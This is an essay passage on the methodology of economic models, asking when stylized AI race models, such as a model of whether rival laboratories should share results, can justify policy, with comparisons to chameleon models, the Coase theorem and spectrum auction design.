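Economists have long known that much of their theory is about what can happen. Fisher (1989), in *Games Economists Play*, contrasted generalizing theory, which derives what must happen from broad assumptions, with exemplifying theory, which shows by example what can happen. He was writing about oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, quote his verdict that economists know "a lot of different things can happen" in such markets. They lacked a theory of how the outcome depends on "well-defined, measurable variables".

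A government could act on a generalizing theory without estimating any probabilities. If every race between rivals who trade safety for speed had to end in disaster, the government would only need to know that such a race had begun. AI race models are exemplifying theory, which shows what can happen rather than what must. Some of their results sound more general, such as the Oxford model's result that more enmity never lowers the risk, but that result holds only for races that follow the model's rules.

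### Models that change colour

Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account of how this begins. A theorist builds a "bookshelf model", whose terms seem to relate to the world and whose assumptions aren't so unrealistic that readers dismiss them at once. The trouble comes when somebody uses the model to support a policy. If a critic attacks the assumptions, the model's user can reply that it was only an illustration and keep recommending the policy.

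Gilboa and colleagues describe this retreat from the modeller's side. An economist may propose a model as an explanation of something real but present it to a hostile audience as a "proof of concept" or "merely an exercise". Gilboa and colleagues see nothing wrong with a model having several interpretations. They compare it to an architect's maquette of a town square, which could be used to show an existing square, propose a new one, or test whether certain buildings would fit, and whose purpose can't be determined from the maquette alone.

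A stylized model of an AI race can serve, like an architect's maquette, only to test whether something is possible. But a modeller who defends the model as merely an exercise should also withdraw any policy recommendation based on it. If a town has paid for a new square because of a maquette, the architect can't answer complaints by explaining that it only tested whether the buildings would fit.

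Armstrong and colleagues end their report by suggesting that the Oxford model "may be of use in planning and regulating" AI development. Anyone who uses it for regulation has to defend its assumptions about real developers. The suggestion alone doesn't make the model a chameleon, but an official would turn it into one by recommending secrecy because of the model and then calling it a mere illustration when asked whether laboratories really choose their level of safety only once.

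Pfleiderer wants models to pass through a "reality filter" before anyone takes them seriously as a basis for policy or even for testing. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test such models instead of rejecting them in advance. This advice is reasonable for markets with decades of data, but nobody can test a model of a final AI race until the race is over. Pfleiderer also rejects giving models equal standing until someone has conducted a definitive test, which for AI races would come too late for any of the models to be used. Anyone judging these models therefore has to rely mainly on the filter, along with tests of single assumptions, such as whether caution slows a developer down.

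### Sharing results between two laboratories

A small calculation shows where the missing judgement of likelihood is needed. Suppose two laboratories each know their own ability, and a government has to decide whether they should also learn each other's. The government is sure that the laboratories follow the Oxford model, but doesn't know whether they are in a moderate race, with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, or a bitter one, with e = 1 and μ = 1.5.

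| Race | Risk if each knows only its own ability | Risk if both abilities are public | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 82.2% | 73.3% | 8.9 points lower |
| Bitter | 50.0% | 51.9% | 1.9 points higher |

If p is the probability that the laboratories are in the bitter race, sharing changes the expected risk by 1.9p − 8.9(1 − p) points. Using unrounded figures, sharing raises the expected risk only if p is more than about 83%. At even odds, it lowers the expected risk by 3.5 points.

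The model shows that the decision whether to share results depends on the effect of sharing in each possible race and the probability of that race. It provides the effects, but the government has to find the probabilities somewhere else, so the model alone is not a reason for real laboratories to share their results.

The 83% also depends on which races the government considers. The table varies the race in which sharing does harm and keeps the moderate race as the alternative.

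| Race in which sharing is harmful | Effect of sharing there | Sharing looks harmful if this race's probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 1.9 points higher | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 6.7 points higher | 57% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 20.6 points higher | 30% |

An advocate of secrecy would cite the race with five teams, and an advocate of openness would cite the bitter race. Both could get the mathematics right and still be doing what Pfleiderer, as quoted by Foss, calls "theoretical cherry picking."

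The threshold also depends on the other harms of sharing. If the government thinks sharing is certain to cause a leak to a third party, and that the leak would be as bad as two extra points of risk, sharing looks harmful once the probability of the bitter race is above 64%.

A government might try to reject the sceptic's second premise by choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that doesn't use probabilities. If only the moderate and bitter races are possible, the highest risk is 82.2% without sharing and 73.3% with it, so the rule favours sharing. But if the government includes races in which μ is close to zero, the highest risk is almost 100% either way, and the rule favours neither policy. The government therefore still has to decide which races are likely enough to include.

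### Writing out the whole argument

In *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, Aydinonat recommends finding these hidden judgements by writing out the full argument. A model's result is the conclusion of a deductive argument from the model's assumptions. When somebody uses that result to support a policy, it becomes a premise in a longer argument, and the other premises have to come from outside the model.

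One of Aydinonat's examples is a model by the economist Sam Peltzman in which safer cars make fast driving less dangerous for the driver, so people drive faster and have more accidents. An economist might conclude that the government should repeal a seat belt requirement. The model's result alone doesn't justify this. Real drivers must also respond this way, and strongly enough to offset most of the requirement's benefit. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Even if it were clear, Aydinonat says, the government would need further evidence that the model was a good guide to this case, given its goals and institutions.

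Here is how an argument for secrecy between laboratories might look when written out:

1. In the bitter race, sharing raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 51.9%.
2. Real laboratories can gain speed by giving up safety.
3. They are hostile enough, and skill matters enough, for sharing to raise the risk.
4. Sharing would tell them about each other's ability, and would not help them check whether a rival was keeping a promise.
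5. Sharing has no other benefit large enough to outweigh the extra risk, such as helping outside researchers find dangerous flaws.
6. Therefore, laboratories should keep their results secret.

Only the premise about the bitter race comes from the model. Someone who cites the theorem and then recommends secrecy leaves out four premises, any of which could be false. Aydinonat observes that people often leave such premises implicit, especially in policy debates.

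### When somebody has claimed an impossibility

An existence proof can refute an argument that assumes something is impossible, such as openness making rivals more dangerous, without estimating how likely it is. But refuting an argument for sharing doesn't show that sharing is wrong. In the moderate race, sharing would lower the risk by 8.9 points even if every argument made for it were unsound.

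Aydinonat describes a famous case in which Ronald Coase used a simple model to challenge an argument for government intervention. Economists in the tradition of Arthur Pigou argued that when a business harms its neighbours, for example through pollution, the government should tax it, restrict it or make it liable. Their model assumed that people could make deals at no cost. In 1960 Coase showed that under this assumption the business and its neighbours would agree on whatever arrangement produced the most wealth, whoever was liable at the start. The case for intervention therefore didn't follow from its own assumptions.

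Coase called the assumption of costless deals very unrealistic, so he did not go on to recommend leaving pollution to private bargaining. He concluded that economists needed to study a world in which deals are costly. His proof refuted an argument and identified a quantity missing from it, and he left the design of real policies to further research.

Gilboa and colleagues give a general account of such criticism. Economists who accept a framework, such as the theory that people pursue their goals and markets reach an equilibrium, may test a claim by asking whether it fits any reasonable application of that framework. If it fits none, as with the claim that a government can solve its budget problems by printing money, they have grounds to reject it. If it fits only some, the test is inconclusive. The framework supports the claim only if every reasonable application leads to it. By this standard,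 the Oxford model is inconclusive about whether sharing makes rivals safer or more dangerous.

People can easily mistake a successful criticism of one view for evidence for the opposite view. According to Gilboa and colleagues, economists once thought it obvious that large swings in consumption over the business cycle were inefficient and that government should smooth them. In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built a highly simplified model in which the best possible path of consumption wasn't smooth. Gilboa and colleagues think this gave economists a reason to reconsider the role of government, even if they didn't accept the model as a description of real economies. But a large later literature did treat the model and its variants that way. Economists needed evidence about real business cycles to justify this, and a proof that efficient swings are possible could not provide it.

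A proof that restraint is possible is less surprising when players meet repeatedly. Game theorists have long known "folk theorems", which show that the threat of future punishment can sustain a great many outcomes in such settings. Gilboa and colleagues say that as theorists extended these theorems to increasingly strange settings, many economists began to suspect that the models were missing something. For readers who know this literature, the useful part of Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing is probably the limits they find, such as how long a firm can hide its progress before a pact fails.

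Gilboa and colleagues also think a theorem can shift the burden of proof. The first welfare theorem, for example, shows that competitive markets are efficient under ideal conditions. They suggest that anyone who proposes a regulation should have to identify how the real market falls short of those conditions. Aydinonat objects that they ask the regulator for evidence but don't ask the regulation's critic to show that a model without any market failures is a good guide.

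The objection is even stronger for AI races, because both sides have a model. Opponents of sharing could point to the bitter race and demand proof that sharing is safe, while supporters could point to the moderate race and demand the same proof for secrecy. Neither side could meet the demand, so the existing policy would stay in place without anyone having shown that it was better. Aydinonat thinks that a varied set of models, together with some evidence, can reasonably convince policy-makers to be more careful, but that a single unrealistic model can't.

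### Knowing what to measure

The Oxford formulas can also show which facts would settle a decision. For two teams that each know their own ability, the table gives a threshold value of μ. Learning each other's ability lowers the risk when μ is below that threshold and raises it when μ is above.

| Enmity (e) | Sharing lowers the risk if μ is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
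| 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 | No value of μ |

A rough measurement might therefore be enough. If researchers established that μ was below 1.4 and enmity was no higher than 0.9, a government could conclude that sharing would lower the risk without measuring enmity more precisely. If they found that each laboratory considered its rival's success as bad as a disaster, the government would know that sharing couldn't lower the risk, whatever μ was. Both conclusions hold only if the laboratories follow the Oxford rules.

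The same approach gives an upper limit on the value of the research. Suppose the moderate and bitter races are equally likely. Without further research, the government would choose to share. A perfect study would let it avoid sharing in the bitter race, which would lower the expected risk by another 0.9 points. If the alternative to the moderate race is instead the two-team race with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, a perfect study would lower the expected risk by 3.3 points, because sharing by mistake would do more harm in that race.

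### Models as cases to compare

In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2011) suggest a source for the weights the sceptic finds missing. They think economists often use a model as a "theoretical case". Someone facing a real problem compares it with this case and with others from experiments, statistics and history, then gives the most weight to the cases that most resemble the problem.

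Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, theory predicts that the first will offer a tiny amount and the second will accept it, but experiments have come out differently. These results would refute the theory if it were a general rule. If the theory and the experiments are instead treated as two cases, they can differ without either refuting the other. An economist advising on a real negotiation would then ask which case it resembles more, given the people involved, the amount of money and the time they have to decide.

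The moderate and bitter races can serve as theoretical cases in the same way. For sharing to look harmful, the government would have to give the bitter race almost five times as much weight as the moderate one. Judgements of similarity could provide these weights, so models can contribute to a policy decision without being forecasts. But whoever makes the comparison has to supply the weights, and the sceptic never denied that a model could help someone who already had them.

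Wichardt (2014), in *Models and Fictions in (Micro-)Economics*, complains that this account doesn't explain what makes a good analogy or why imaginary cases should have the same value as real ones. Aydinonat adds that if similarity remains this vague, anything resembles anything else in some respect. Wichardt suggests that the story told around a model helps readers decide which of its properties to compare with reality. The Oxford story draws attention to hostility and skill but doesn't specify how much each should count. Giving imaginary cases the same standing as real ones is especially risky with AI races, because theorists can invent races much faster than anyone can observe real developers.

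### Cheap precautions and opposite dangers

Some people would defend acting on a mere possibility when the danger is grave and the precaution is cheap. For example, a $10 million precaution against a disaster that would cost $1 trillion is worth its price if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than one in 100,000. Nobody could measure such a small effect, but it might still be reasonable to believe in it.

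However, the same precaution might *raise* the probability by one in 100,000. Race models make this problem hard to ignore because they show that opposite dangers are both possible. A laboratory can keep its results secret as a precaution against the bitter race or share them as a precaution against the moderate race, but it can't do both. Similarly, a state might pause in case its own system fails, or race in case a more careless rival wins.

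If a disaster is equally bad either way, its severity doesn't help a government choose between opposite precautions. It only makes a small difference in probability more important. With $1 trillion at stake, a net change of one in 100,000 is worth $10 million, and a government that raises the probability by mistake loses that amount plus the price of the precaution. A proof that both dangers are possible doesn't show which precaution would lower the overall probability of disaster.

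This objection doesn't rule out every precaution. A smoke alarm could start a fire through an electrical fault, but people still install them because plenty of evidence shows that alarms prevent far more harm than they cause. When a precaution could also increase the danger it is meant to reduce, we need similar evidence of which effect is larger, and the possibility of disaster is a reason to look for it.

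It may also be possible to redesign a precaution so that it avoids the opposite danger. For example, an outside evaluator could certify a laboratory's pace but not its ability. This wouldn't work perfectly, because a rival that knew where the laboratory had started could use the certificate to estimate its current ability.

It also matters whether a government can undo its choice. It can keep results secret for a year and then share them, but it can't take back what a laboratory has learned about a rival. This is some reason to wait before sharing, while researchers measure enmity and the importance of skill. That reason is weaker if the race is short, because the laboratories may finish before the researchers have an answer.

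### From auction theory to working auctions

Game theory has helped shape at least one important public policy. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission began to auction licences to use parts of the radio spectrum, and game theorists helped write the rules. They proposed selling many licences at once, over many rounds, so that companies could watch the prices and switch between licences. They also saw that companies might wait for others to bid first, so the rules took bidding rights away from companies that stayed inactive.

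No theorem showed that these rules would work for the actual licences. A licence for one region could be worth more to a company that also won the region next door, which made the bidding much harder to analyse than in a textbook auction. Experimenters therefore ran laboratory auctions to see how people behaved under the proposed rules and to look for faults in the software. The FCC kept adjusting the rules after real sales had begun. For example, after companies used the last digits of their bids to send messages to one another, the FCC made them choose their bids from a fixed list of amounts.

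Aydinonat mentions Anna Alexandrova's idea that a model can provide an open formula, which researchers use to form a hypothesis about a particular case. That idea fits this history well. Bidding theory suggested what might go wrong and which rules might prevent it, and the experimenters and the FCC then found out what did go wrong with real people and real software.

Theory alone can overstate what is achievable. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a 1991 theorem which shows, roughly, that one can design rules to achieve almost any social goal that depends on people's preferences. Some economists welcomed it as a recipe for designing such rules, while others concluded that a theory implying so much was possible must be missing something. A theorem showing that a good agreement between AI developers exists would raise the same doubt until someone had tried such an agreement.

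Researchers could first test an AI agreement in the laboratory. Volunteers could play a race game in which a careless winner wipes out everybody's earnings, so the danger would be shared, unlike in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. The players would agree on a safe pace before the race. Players in some groups would then see their rivals' ability, those in other groups their rivals' choices, and those in the rest only a certificate that a rival had kept to the pace. If the certificates led to as many safe choices as full information did, designers would have a reason to try them with companies.

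Companies could also rehearse inspections. A company's staff would hide a harmless violation, such as an unreported training run, and an evaluator would try to find it and record how long that took. That time is close to the delay L in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has to be short for some pacts to last. A rehearsal could measure the delay, but working out how short it would have to be for real companies also requires estimates of the hazard and the profits at stake.

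AI developers could adopt a limited agreement, perhaps covering one kind of dangerous capability for six months, and revise it when it expired. They might find that companies had evaded it by moving work to partners outside the agreement, much as bidders in spectrum auctions used the last digits of their bids to signal to rivals.

AI agreements would be harder to improve in this way than auctions. The FCC had legal authority over its auctions, could see every bid, and could hold another sale if one went badly. Rival states have no common authority, a violation may stay hidden, and nobody can repeat a race that has ended in catastrophe. The trials therefore have to happen early, when companies have less to gain by cheating than near the end. The parties could partly allow for this difference by agreeing in advance to tighten the rules as the stakes rise, for example by inspecting more often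 whenever a rehearsal takes too long to find the hidden violation.
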